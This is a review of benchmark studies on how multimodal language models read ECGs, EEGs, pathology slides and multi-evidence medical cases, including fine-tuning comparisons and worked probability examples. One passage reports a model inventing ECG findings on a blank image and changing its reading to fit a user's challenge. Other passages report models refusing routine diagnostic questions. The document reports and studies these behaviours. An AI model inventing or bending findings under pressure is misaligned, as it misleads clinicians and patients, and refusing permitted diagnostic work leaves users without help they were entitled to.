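The image vectors made the model depend on the right ECG, but LoRA was more accurate on both tasks while hardly using the ECG. The margin between results with the right and wrong ECG can grow because the model improves with the right one or because it gets worse with the wrong one. On the deterioration task, most of the change came from improvement with the right ECG. Adding the margin to the training raised accuracy with the patient's own ECG from 63.4% to 67.5% and lowered accuracy with another patient's ECG from 63.7% to 62.1%.

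The untrained models may still be able to read ECGs, because the task tested whether they could predict outcomes rather than interpret the trace. With LoRA, the records alone were enough to reach 74.7% on intensive care, so the ECG may have had little to add. The study does show that small open models can respond to a patient's ECG after training, and that a good prediction does not prove they did so.

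A model's description of a trace can also depend on the conversation rather than the image. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model given a blank image first declined to assess it, then described an irregular rhythm without P waves, and later said the image appeared empty. With a real ECG, it correctly diagnosed a heart attack in the front wall of the heart and ruled out one in the back wall because leads V1 and V2 had no tall R waves. When challenged with an argument for a back-wall heart attack, it reported tall R waves in those leads. These are single examples, but they show why asking a model to look again is not an independent check.

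### Why examination scores are higher

Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.9% on the ECGs in the Korean licensing examination, but only 13.4 out of 100 for diagnosis in the test by Jin and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 89.8% on the Korean examination, while ChatGPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 61.8% on the German ward. Both comparisons are within one generation of models, so most of these large gaps must be due to differences between the tests.

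The image-removal tests showed that the history and the options in an examination question can suggest the answer without the image. Soubh cites a study in which clinical context raised GPT-4's accuracy on ECGs from 19% to 45%. The review *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that Google's medical model Med-Gemini diagnoses ECGs more accurately when it also has information about the patient.

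The traces and the scoring also differ. Examiners tend to choose ECGs that clearly show one condition, which is all the candidate has to recognise. The German ward's patients often had several abnormalities or borderline measurements, and the models had to answer nine questions about each patient's ECG. ChatGPT-5's plain accuracy fell to 60.6% on the ECGs that the doctors rated most difficult. A clear trace does not guarantee an accurate reading, however, since models also failed on the textbook-like cases in ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark.

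A model can therefore score well on examinations and still read ECGs poorly. It can choose the right answer from an overall impression of the trace, the patient's history and a short list of options, without being able to measure a PR interval. How much each of these contributes is unknown, because neither the Polish nor the Korean study reports ECG scores without the images. GPT-5.6, which scored 82.1% on signal traces in the Polish study, may also read ECGs better than the general models in these tests of ECG diagnosis, because it is newer.

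### Brain waves, fetal heart traces and sleep

There is much less evidence on other biosignals. *EEGProbe* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of general models on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. It tested 11 models on 620 questions in 13 categories. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 41.6% overall.

| Task | Questions | Guessing | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mean of 11 models |
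|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a seizure | 50 | 50% | 64% | 52.9% |
| Identify the sleep stage | 50 | 25% | 34% | 27.1% |
| Match the EEG to the picture seen | 50 | 25% | 24% | 26.9% |
| Interpret the frequency bands | 50 | – | 80.8% | 48.1% |

With only 50 questions per task, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's seizure score runs from 50% to 76%, so the model may have been guessing. Seven of the 11 models scored exactly 50% on seizures. If half of the recordings showed a seizure, a model would get that score by giving the same answer every time.

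GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could describe the frequencies in free text, even though sleep stages also depend heavily on those frequencies. This could mean that it extracts features from an EEG better than it infers a state from them, the reverse of the pattern for ECGs. But the frequency score includes credit for partly correct answers, and Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing it with the other scores.

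The set-up probably made the test harder than necessary. The models received the EEG as long lists of numbers instead of a plot, with any optional reasoning mode turned off. The researchers also discarded every question that at least one of four language models answered correctly without the EEG. Like the similar filter that Asadi and colleagues used, this one can remove sound questions because of lucky guesses. If the four models guessed at random, the filter would discard 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of yes-or-no questions and 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of four-option questions.

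These are also short extracts. *ERIA* (2026) points out that a clinical EEG report covers a long recording, including its technical quality, background activity and any seizures, and that writing one requires reconciling uncertain evidence. Classifying every extract would still leave much of that work undone.

Results for fetal heart monitoring are more optimistic, but only for systems built or trained for it. *CTG-Insight* (Sun and Hu, 2025) used separate AI agents to examine the baseline heart rate, its variability, accelerations, decelerations and a wave-like pattern that can signal danger, and another agent to combine their results. The system reached 96.4% accuracy and an F1 score of 97.8% on one dataset. If the F1 score refers to a single class, the two figures imply that at least about 80% of cases belonged to that class, so always predicting it would have been at least about 80% accurate.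 *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) also reported that language models outperformed networks designed for these traces.

General models have done worse on the same signal. In the Korean examination, 51 models averaged 50.5% on fetal heart traces, the lowest score for any type of image. The 50 sleep questions in *EEGProbe* test only whether a model can name sleep stages in short extracts, not whether it could follow a whole night's recording or diagnose a sleep disorder from it.

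## Combining images, signals, laboratory values and history

A patient with a puzzling illness may have a written history, several scans, a tissue slide, an ECG and pages of laboratory results. A doctor first lists the diseases that could explain these findings, called the differential diagnosis, and then chooses one, giving more weight to findings that fit only one disease than to those that fit many.

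### Weighing a slide against a history

The likelihood ratio (LR) measures how strongly a finding favours one disease over another:

LR = P(finding | disease A) / P(finding | disease B)

A finding with a ratio of 1 doesn't help to choose between the two diseases, however abnormal it is. To combine several findings, multiply the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

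Suppose, in an invented example, that a patient has a swollen lymph node caused by either tuberculosis or lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system), and that the two are equally likely at first. The patient has lived with someone who had tuberculosis, and such contact is four times as common among tuberculosis patients as among lymphoma patients. A biopsy slide then shows abnormal cells that appear in 95% of lymphomas but in only 1% of nodes with tuberculosis.

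| Evidence so far | Ratio of the new finding | Odds, tuberculosis to lymphoma | Probability of lymphoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| History | 4 for tuberculosis | 4 : 1 | 20% |
| History and slide | 95 for lymphoma | 4 : 95 | 96% |

The slide should easily outweigh the history. A reader who treated the slide findings as only twice as likely with lymphoma as with tuberculosis would still put tuberculosis at 67% and choose the wrong disease. The calculation assumes the findings are independent within each disease. But fever and night sweats, for example, often occur together, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

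Misreading an image can lead to the same mistake as weighing the evidence badly. If a model reports abnormal cells in 70% of lymphomas but also in 30% of tuberculosis cases, its report has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 in favour of lymphoma. Someone who had only that report and the history would be right to consider tuberculosis more likely, at 63%. Researchers can separate the two problems by giving the model the correct findings in words. When Oh and colleagues did this for ECGs, GPT-5.2 reached the right diagnosis 86% of the time.

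### From a list to one diagnosis

In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on two separate tasks using 452 published cases. Each model wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses, then chose the final diagnosis from four options. The cases had an average of four kinds of visual evidence and a maximum of seven, including scans, microscope images, laboratory tables and EEGs. Two physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, worked through the 398 English cases together and agreed on each answer.

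| Reader (English cases) | Diagnosis on the list | Correct final choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two senior physicians | 77.1% | 72.1% | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 64.6% | 20.4 points |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.2% | 64.1% | 22.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 62.8% | 17.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6% | 60.5% | 28.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.6% | 49.9% | 23.7 points |

The four proprietary models in the table made better lists than the physicians but worse final choices. The size of the drop from list score to final-choice score means little, because the two scores are on different scales. A list earns credit if any entry is right, so a longer list is more likely to score, while a random guess on the final question is right 25% of the time. GPT-5 also graded the lists and wrote the incorrect answer options, which may help explain why GPT-5.2, a closely related model,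 had both the best lists and the largest drop.

Chen and colleagues also had the models choose a final diagnosis from their own lists, and GPT-5 graded both the lists and the final diagnoses on a scale up to 5. GPT-5.2's score fell from 4.52 for its lists to 3.47 for its final diagnoses, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 4.36 to 3.48. So models can list a good diagnosis and then choose a worse one. The physicians did not do this task, so we can't tell whether their scores would have fallen less.

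Ranked lists allow a cleaner comparison because they show both whether a model included the main diagnosis and whether it ranked that diagnosis first. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models for ten diagnoses in order of likelihood for each of 625 cases, most of them rare or unusual. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Diagnosis in top ten | Diagnosis ranked first | Ranked first when listed |
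|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 51.5% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.9% | 42.4% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.1% | 42.7% | 73% |
| MedGemma 27B | 43.7% | 29.3% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 31.0% | 71% |

These models left the correct diagnosis off the list more often than they ranked it too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted it in 32% of cases and ranked it below first place in another 16.5%. The lists were therefore much weaker than in MEDSYN, which tested mostly newer models and accepted near matches, whereas MedReaMM required a diagnosis to match the official disease code. Fifteen of the 23 models had top-ten accuracy below 50%, and a second matching method, based on similar wording, gave even lower scores.

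Some errors may come from a model's prior estimate of how likely a disease is, rather than from how it interprets the evidence. Wei and colleagues tested this on 180 rare-disease cases by telling models that the patient's condition was rare. With this hint, Claude Sonnet 4 included the correct diagnosis in its top five in 58.9% of cases, up from 52.2%, although the hint contained no new findings. Most other models gained less, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell by about one percentage point. Doctors could not give this hint for an undiagnosed patient, because they would not yet know that the condition was rare.

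### How far each piece of evidence moves the answer

To measure how much weight a model gives to one kind of evidence, Chen and colleagues withhold it and record how far the model's probabilities for the answers shift. They call this Evidence Sensitivity. For all the evidence *E*, one kind of evidence *e*ₘ and the possible answers *y*, it is

*S*ₘ = JSD(*p*(*y* | *E*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *E* without *e*ₘ)).

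JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*. With *M* as their average:

JSD(*P* ‖ *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The sensitivity runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the two sets have no answer in common. In the lymph node example, withholding the slide lowers the probability of lymphoma from 96% to 20%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.50. For the reader who underrated the slide, the probability falls only from 33% to 20%, which gives about 0.02. The sensitivity measures how large a shift is, but not whether the shift is towards the right answer.

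If a model understood an image as well as an expert's description of it, both should shift its answer by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues summarise the mismatch over all cases as

Σ(*S*image − *S*text)² / Σ(*S*text)²,

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a model that ignores every image. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters, and the averages were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98. The images did affect the answers, but not in the cases or amounts that the expert text did. With microscope images, the picture moved the answer less than the text in over 70% of cases. Laboratory tables had an even larger mismatch, 1.08 to 1.15, perhaps because the expert text interprets the results while the picture only lists them.

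These small models did worse with the patient's history than without it. Without the history and physical examination, Lingshu answered 28 more of the 398 questions correctly, HuatuoGPT-Vision 14 more and Qwen2.5-VL two more. Replacing the history with random text of the same length also raised all three scores slightly. A reader who weighed evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse for knowing the history. In the examination studies, by contrast, the question text usually helped more than the image. The results probably differ because MEDSYN's wrong options are closely related to the right one, so the same history fits several of them.

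All three models scored below 40% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so stronger models may behave differently. Chen and colleagues report that models with a smaller mismatch were more accurate, but three models that differ by only 0.05 cannot establish this.

### Misread images or poor reasoning?

Replacing the raw images with expert descriptions raised the scores of all nine models tested this way. GPT-5.2 rose from 60.5% to 75.1% and o3 from 64.1% to 75.4%, both slightly above the physicians, who had worked from the images. Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 49.9% to 65.6%. Much of the models' trouble with the final choice therefore came from misreading the images. However, the descriptions also contained some of the experts' reasoning, because they came from published case discussions, kept any interpretation the experts had stated, and covered the details the experts had considered worth describing.

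Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, found an even larger effect in radiology. Their test, MedThinkVQA, has 720 cases averaging eight images each, and the model chooses among five diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 57.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 55.3% and GPT-5.2 at 54.9%. The researchers then gave four other models a radiologist's summary of the images, or had each model write its own descriptions first. The accuracies below are calculated from the published gains.

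| Model | Without a summary | With an expert's summary | Change with the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 46% | about 88% | −7.0 to −9.5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | about 44% | about 85% | −6.5 to −12.0 points |
| MedGemma 27B | about 35% | about 76% | −3.5 to −12.5 points |
| GPT-5-nano | about 32% | about 82% | −3.0 to −6.0 points |

With the expert's summary, the small GPT-5-nano far outscored the best large model working from images. However, the summaries come from teaching cases, which were written with the known diagnosis in mind, so they can point to the answer much more directly than a neutral description would. The last column is better evidence of poor perception, because the models' own descriptions often left out the side, position or pattern of an abnormality, and the models then reasoned from those descriptions.

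Yao and colleagues attribute over 70% of errors to reading images and linking the different views, but their figures vary with the method. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps and found 44 faulty; 77% of these involved misread or missed image evidence and 23% involved faulty reasoning. GPT-5 found image errors in 64% of 1,509 faulty steps and reasoning errors in 39%, and could give a step more than one label. Neither count has a separate category for failures to link views.

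The selection of cases also raises these figures. Yao and colleagues removed more than 1,200 cases that a set of text-only models could all solve, so the remaining cases depend heavily on the images. Misread images would probably account for a smaller share of the errors in cases where the history is more informative.

Models in MedReaMM also failed for reasons other than misreading images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described medical images almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.8 against 81.9 out of 100), but it scored only 59.7 for disease knowledge and its lists of diagnoses were far weaker. Wei and colleagues found that image understanding, disease knowledge and the ability to integrate evidence all rose with diagnostic accuracy across nine models. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so this doesn't show which ability matters most. The integration test also gave the models the correct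 diagnosis and asked them to justify it, which is easier than choosing between competing diagnoses.

#### When longer reasoning helps

On MedThinkVQA, reasoning before answering usually added 5 to 7 points. GPT-5's gain rose to as much as 8.1 points as the researchers showed it more of each patient's images. Among the open models, the larger Qwen3.5 models benefited most, while Qwen3-VL and the small Qwen3.5 models gained little or inconsistently. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did worse with reasoning because it mostly repeated its first misreadings.

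Yao and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning helps only when a model has read the images reliably. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, but those models also differ in size and training. GPT-5-nano is an exception, since it scored only 24.4% without reasoning but gained 6.4 points with it, more than GPT-5.2 did. In MedReaMM, telling models to reason step by step raised the top-five scores of five models by 1.4 to 10.5 points but lowered that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 20.2% to 11.8%. Longer reasoning can therefore hurt a very weak model, though poor perception may not be the cause.

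### Cases described mainly in words

Models achieve their strongest diagnostic results in evaluations that require little perception. The best-known system evaluated this way is Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests one step at a time instead of receiving the whole case at once (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

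*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first doctor tracks the three leading diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding, an informal version of the likelihood-ratio calculation. Another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the rest choose tests, limit costs and check the panel's work. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers the panel's requests in words. If the panel orders a CT scan, it receives a description of the result and does not have to read the scan itself.

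One patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and confirmed the right diagnosis for $795.

On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), o3 alone scored 78.6%, and the standard panel raised this to 81.9% while cutting the cost of tests by 40%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the underlying model. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain was 11 points. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, since the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

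The version published in *Science* in October 2026 scored 83%. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that general physicians scored 22% without reference works and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Hospitals would send such difficult patients to specialists or a team, so the doctors' scores understate what medicine can normally achieve. All 304 journal patients were ill, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person.

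In a small part of *MedReaMM*, GPT-4.1 and three gastroenterologists received expert descriptions of the images for 46 questions on digestive diseases. GPT-4.1 answered 47.8% correctly, while the gastroenterologists scored 10.9%. The specialists worked alone, many cases involved diseases outside their field, and a question with several correct options counted only if they chose exactly the right set. In another *Science* study, from April 2026, a preview version of OpenAI's o1 also outperformed practising physicians on emergency patients, using real hospital records, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. The researchers stressed that the model relied on text alone, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

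These results are good evidence that models can draw inferences from findings that someone else has described. The orchestrator also has to decide what to ask, so a helpful case description cannot explain its whole score. But a phrase such as "ring-enhancing lesion" contains an expert's reading of a scan, and the MEDSYN and MedThinkVQA results suggest that models would be much less accurate if they had to interpret the scan themselves.

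#### What the text adds to an image

Inference is harder to separate from helpful text in *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, a preprint by Sheng, Shen and colleagues. They gave three models 272 of the journal's picture quizzes, each with five options, first without the clinical text and then with it.

| Model | Image alone | Image and text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
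| Claude 3.7 | 47.1% | 89.0% | 41.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 88.6% | 29.8 points |
| Doubao | 42.6% | 71.0% | 28.3 points |

Sheng and colleagues did not test the models on the text alone. But GPT-5 scored 67.56% on the journal's image questions without seeing the images, which suggests that the text alone accounts for a large part of the gain. The quizzes go back to 2009, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen them in training.

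The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. The preprint's 46.7% score for physicians is the share of cases in which at least half of the respondents were right. With five options, the correct answer can be the most popular with much less than half the votes. The average respondent scored 50.1%, and in an earlier study that the preprint cites, the respondents' collective answer was right 90.8% of the time.

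Adding the text also made some correct answers wrong. It corrected 120 of Claude 3.7's answers and made six wrong, and for GPT-4o it corrected 89 and made eight wrong. In one case where it led to an error, an MRI showed ring-shaped lesions in the brain and a microscope image showed branching, thread-like bacteria. From the images alone, both models correctly chose nocardiosis, a bacterial infection. The text added that the patient was elderly and had a weakened immune system, and that the bacteria were Gram-positive rods, and both models switched to listeriosis. All three facts fit either infection, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and they should hardly have changed the odds, whereas the branching threads favour nocardiosis.

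## Whether medical fine-tuning closes the gap

Further training on medical images should help if general models misread slides and traces because they have seen too few of them, but the results for ECG models were mixed. ECG-R1's first guesses were far more accurate than those of the general model it came from, but it was hardly better at supplying the evidence for them. Results for other images are similarly mixed in paired comparisons, which test a fine-tuned model against the exact general model it was made from. Fine-tuning often raises accuracy, but much of the increase remains when researchers remove the image or replace it with the wrong one.

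### What fine-tuning changes

A VLM has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, and developers choose which of these to update. If they freeze the encoder, training can only improve how the model uses details that the encoder already preserves. Zhong and colleagues froze the encoder, trained the connector and added small LoRA weights to the language model, which takes little compute. MedGemma replaces Gemma 3's encoder with one already trained on medical images, which Google froze while training the rest of the model. Comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 therefore tests a new encoder and a retrained language model at once.

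Most of the training pairs come from sources where people had already matched medical images with text. LLaVA-Med was trained on figures and captions from PubMed Central, an archive of research papers. MedCLIP was trained on about 570,000 chest X-ray pairs, PLIP on pathology images posted on Twitter, and Quilt-LLaVA on the commentary in pathology videos. For PathGen-LLaVA, AI agents generated 1.6 million pairs. Captions and reports may not describe what the image shows. A caption may name a tumour without describing the cells that identify it, and a hospital report may refer to an earlier scan that the model never receives.

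In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a reference answer. Developers trained the pathology model Patho-R1 and MedVLM-R1, a small medical reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, the other main method. As with SmartPath-R1, rewarding the right final answer does not by itself teach a model to find the evidence.

### How the loss can fall without the image

Supervised training reduces the next-word loss. For visual tokens *v*, the user's text *u* and a reference answer made of the pieces *r*₁ to *r*_T, it is

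*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*r*ₜ | *v*, *u*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁).

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the reference answer, regardless of whether that probability comes from the image, the question or the earlier words of the answer.

Suppose every training question asks whether a breast tissue sample is benign or malignant, and 80% of the images show malignant samples.

| What the model has learned | Probability of "malignant" | Average loss | Accuracy |
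|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there are two answers | 0.5 for every image | 0.69 | 50% |
| How common each answer is | 0.8 for every image | 0.50 | 80% |
| To read the image perfectly | 1 or 0 | 0 | 100% |

The model in the second row has gained 30 points without using the image at all, and it would keep them on any test with the same mix of cases. Only the remaining loss of 0.50 gives it a reason to use the image. In general, the most that images can take off the average loss is

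H(*r* | *u*) − H(*r* | *v*, *u*),

where the first term is the lowest loss possible from the text alone and the second is the lowest possible from text and image together. When the questions give away most of the answers, this difference is small.

Long answers further dilute the effect of the image. Suppose only one word of a 40-word explanation, the diagnosis, depends on the image. If the model learns medical phrasing and its loss on each of the other 39 words falls from 1.0 to 0.5, its total loss falls by 19.5. Raising the probability it gives the correct diagnosis from 50% to 100% lowers the loss by only 0.69.

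### Explanations written without the signal

Training on written explanations should help a model connect its diagnosis with findings. But expert explanations are expensive, so developers may ask a language model to write them. This is a problem if the language model receives the diagnosis but not the signal. Given only the label "left bundle branch block", it will write that the QRS complex is wide and the R waves are notched, because those are the textbook findings.

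If *x* is the signal, *y* the label and *e* the explanation, then

*p*(*e* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*e* | *y*).

Once the model has inferred the label, the signal doesn't help it predict the explanation any further. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to recognise the disease from the trace's overall appearance and then list its usual findings. If notches were visible in 70% of traces from patients with the disease but mentioned in every explanation, the model would learn to report them every time. Even if all its diagnoses were right, it would wrongly report notches in 30% of these patients, and the loss would penalise it for describing their traces accurately.

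Jin and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem in training ECG-R1 by giving the language model measurements from each recording. Zhong and colleagues faced a related problem when they had GPT-4 write questions about retinal images from clinical notes, without the images. Such notes also contain the patient's history and other test results, so a note about high eye pressure, for example, could lead to a question that a retinal image couldn't answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore prompted GPT-4 to ask only what the image could answer, and people checked the questions afterwards.

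### PathBind and the source of the gains

PathBind, a July 2026 benchmark described in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, tests what fine-tuning adds in pathology. The researchers began with 13,139 questions from five public sets and removed every question that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly without images. From the remaining 8,590, they removed those that at least three of five other language models got right, which left 6,356. If all seven models had guessed independently among four options, this filter would have discarded about 16% of sound questions, far fewer than Asadi and colleagues' filter.

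Two pathologists independently reviewed the remaining questions, and a senior colleague helped settle disagreements. They initially agreed in 94% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. They removed 2,125 near-duplicates, 130 questions whose images contained revealing text, and 310 others. They then chose 1,500 of the rest, divided equally among six skills that range from recognising tissue to interpreting stains.

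Another 600 questions come from a private teaching atlas, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. GPT-5.4 drafted these from the images, and the pathologists corrected or rejected the drafts. The last 500 of PathBind's 2,600 samples test grounding, and each pairs a description of a feature with a box around it. The reviewers rejected 970 of the 2,467 candidates for this part because the existing boxes were inaccurate.

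The filter left in some questions that models can answer from the text alone. On the 1,500 public questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.1% without images and GPT-5.4 scored 49.8%. These scores add up to 104.9%, so both models must have been right on at least 4.9% of the questions. The filter had removed every question that both answered correctly, so either their answers changed between runs or the questions changed.

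The table compares general models with versions trained for pathology or medicine. All columns except the last show PathBind scores. The changes in image gain are calculated from the published averages.

| General model → fine-tuned model | With image | Without image | Change in image gain | Change on the public sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B → Quilt-LLaVA | 46.1% → 47.6% | 36.1% → 38.9% | −1.3 points | −2.8 points |
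| LLaVA-1.5-13B → PathGen-LLaVA | 49.3% → 62.8% | 36.5% → 45.9% | +4.1 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B → HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 49.7% → 52.7% | 34.6% → 34.7% | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Patho-R1-7B | 53.8% → 63.6% | 35.2% → 45.6% | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Lingshu-7B | 53.8% → 64.1% | 35.2% → 44.7% | +0.8 | +1.9 |

Every fine-tuned model was more accurate than its general version. But except for HuatuoGPT-Vision, the fine-tuned models improved mostly or entirely on questions they could answer without the image. General models had the largest image gains on PathBind, with 25.9 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 24.1 for GPT-5.4, while no fine-tuned model gained more than 20.

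#### Patho-R1 and its base model

The paper's main example is Patho-R1 on a small test portion of PathMMU, one of the public sets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.6% with images and 30.5% without, while Patho-R1 scored 63.1% and 47.8%. A change in accuracy is the change without images plus the change in image gain:

11.5 = 17.3 − 5.8

The paper calls this pattern the "domain training illusion" because the better score hides a smaller contribution from the image. However, the drop in image gain is weak evidence that Patho-R1 uses images less. On the full PathMMU test, its image gain was 0.6 points higher than its base model's, not 5.8 points lower. Patho-R1 also had less room to gain because it already answered more questions correctly from the text alone. Of the questions each model missed without images, adding images corrected a net 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 29% for Patho-R1.

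The researchers also gave the models another image from the same part of PathMMU. These are the points that each model lost when the wrong image replaced the right one:

| Pair | General model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Quilt-LLaVA | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B and PathGen-LLaVA | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Patho-R1-7B | 17.1 | 18.5 |

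In all four pairs, the fine-tuned model depended on the right image at least as much as the general model did, so fine-tuning did not make these models ignore images. But most of the improvement remained with the wrong image. Patho-R1 beat its base model by 11.5 points with the right image and by 10.1 with the wrong one. PathGen-LLaVA scored 62.6% with the right image and 57.4% with the wrong one, so a hospital that saw only the 62.6% would greatly overestimate how well the model reads slides.

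#### What attention maps can show

For the grounding test, the researchers asked each model to locate a described feature and recorded how much attention the words of the description gave to each part of the image. They marked the 20% of the image with the most attention and compared it with the pathologists' box:

IoU = area in both / area in either

Fine-tuning made attention less precise in two of the four model pairs and slightly more precise in the other two. Across the 500 samples, Patho-R1 scored 15.0%, down from 19.7% for its base model, and Quilt-LLaVA scored 10.4%, down from 14.1%. PathGen-LLaVA and HuatuoGPT-Vision improved on their base models by 1.2 and 1.6 points.

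The low scores are partly due to the method. The median box covers 4.8% of the image and the marked area covers 20%, so even a marked area that contains the whole box can score no more than 4.8/20 = 24%. However, marking only the top 5% of the image did not help much, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 21.1%.

Attention is also an imperfect sign of what a model uses. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the useful vector may not lie over the feature. A large attention weight on a patch also does not prove that the patch changed the answer. The researchers acknowledge that attention naturally spreads over similar areas and that models trained to draw boxes have an advantage on this test. They therefore rely on comparisons within pairs, but fine-tuning could still make a model worse at following a request to locate something without making it worse at diagnosis. Hiding the boxed area and checking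 whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

### Four tasks of rising difficulty

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested two pairs of small models on four yes-or-no tasks. The tasks, in order of expected difficulty, were detecting brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in photographs of moles, and invasive breast cancer on small tissue images. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without. One pair was Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. The other, LLaVA 1.6 and LLaVA-Med 1.5, is not an exact match because the versions differ.

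McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives no consistent advantage and helps only on easy tasks. On brain tumours, MedGemma reached an F1 score of 83, compared with 70 for the general Gemma, but LLaVA-Med scored 25, compared with 66 for LLaVA. On breast cancer, MedGemma fell to 38, below Gemma, and LLaVA scored 13.

F1 scores make the models harder to compare. When half the images are positive, a model that always says "yes" has an F1 of 67 and one that always says "no" has an F1 of 0, although each is right half the time. On pneumonia, LLaVA-Med gave every image the same answer, and that answer changed with the wording of the prompt. It was right on 50 of the 100 images with every wording, while its F1 switched between 0 and 67. Accuracy is more informative, and it shows a clear advantage for MedGemma on pneumonia.

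| Question | Gemma 3 correct | Gemma 3 refused | MedGemma correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia | 56% | 6% | 56% |
| A) No pneumonia, B) Pneumonia | 52% | 1% | 75% |
| Is the image normal? | 56% | 0% | 70% |
| Is the image abnormal? | 51% | 10% | 68% |
| Does it contain pneumonia? | 15% | 84% | 72% |
| The same, with typical signs listed | 41% | 45% | 76% |

Even without counting refusals, MedGemma was right about 70% of the time and Gemma about 60%. But swapping the two answer options changed MedGemma's accuracy by 19 points on the same 100 X-rays. Fine-tuning improved its answers without making them stable. General models showed the same weakness when given reformatted tables.

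All of these questions included an instruction to answer in one word. Without it, MedGemma's average accuracy across the four tasks fell from 68% to 36%, mainly because it refused to answer 38% of the time. The question wordings are also not all equivalent. A harmless mole is not normal skin, so a model could reasonably call it abnormal and be marked wrong on the melanoma task.

#### Was the knowledge there all along?

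McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether the models had extracted more from the images than their short answers showed. Each model wrote a free-form description of the image, and GPT-5.1 made a diagnosis from the description alone. This raised F1 on pneumonia to about 65 for Gemma and MedGemma, but hardly changed MedGemma's score on brain tumours. On breast cancer, all four models stayed near chance, so their descriptions contained little that GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, could use.

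To see whether the encoder was at fault, they measured how well its vectors separated images with and without the disease. The silhouette score for an image is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to images of its own class and *b* its average distance to the other class. A score near 1 means separate clusters, and a score near 0 means that the classes overlap. The averages were only 0.10 for brain tumours and 0.026 for chest X-rays.

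The encoders may have kept the information despite these scores. Image differences unrelated to the disease, such as brightness or the patient's size, can keep the classes from forming clusters even if a linear probe could tell them apart. Takeda and Sakai found that such a probe worked well on MedGemma's encoder with other images of breast tissue. The failure on breast cancer may therefore occur after the encoder, though only a probe on the same images could confirm this.

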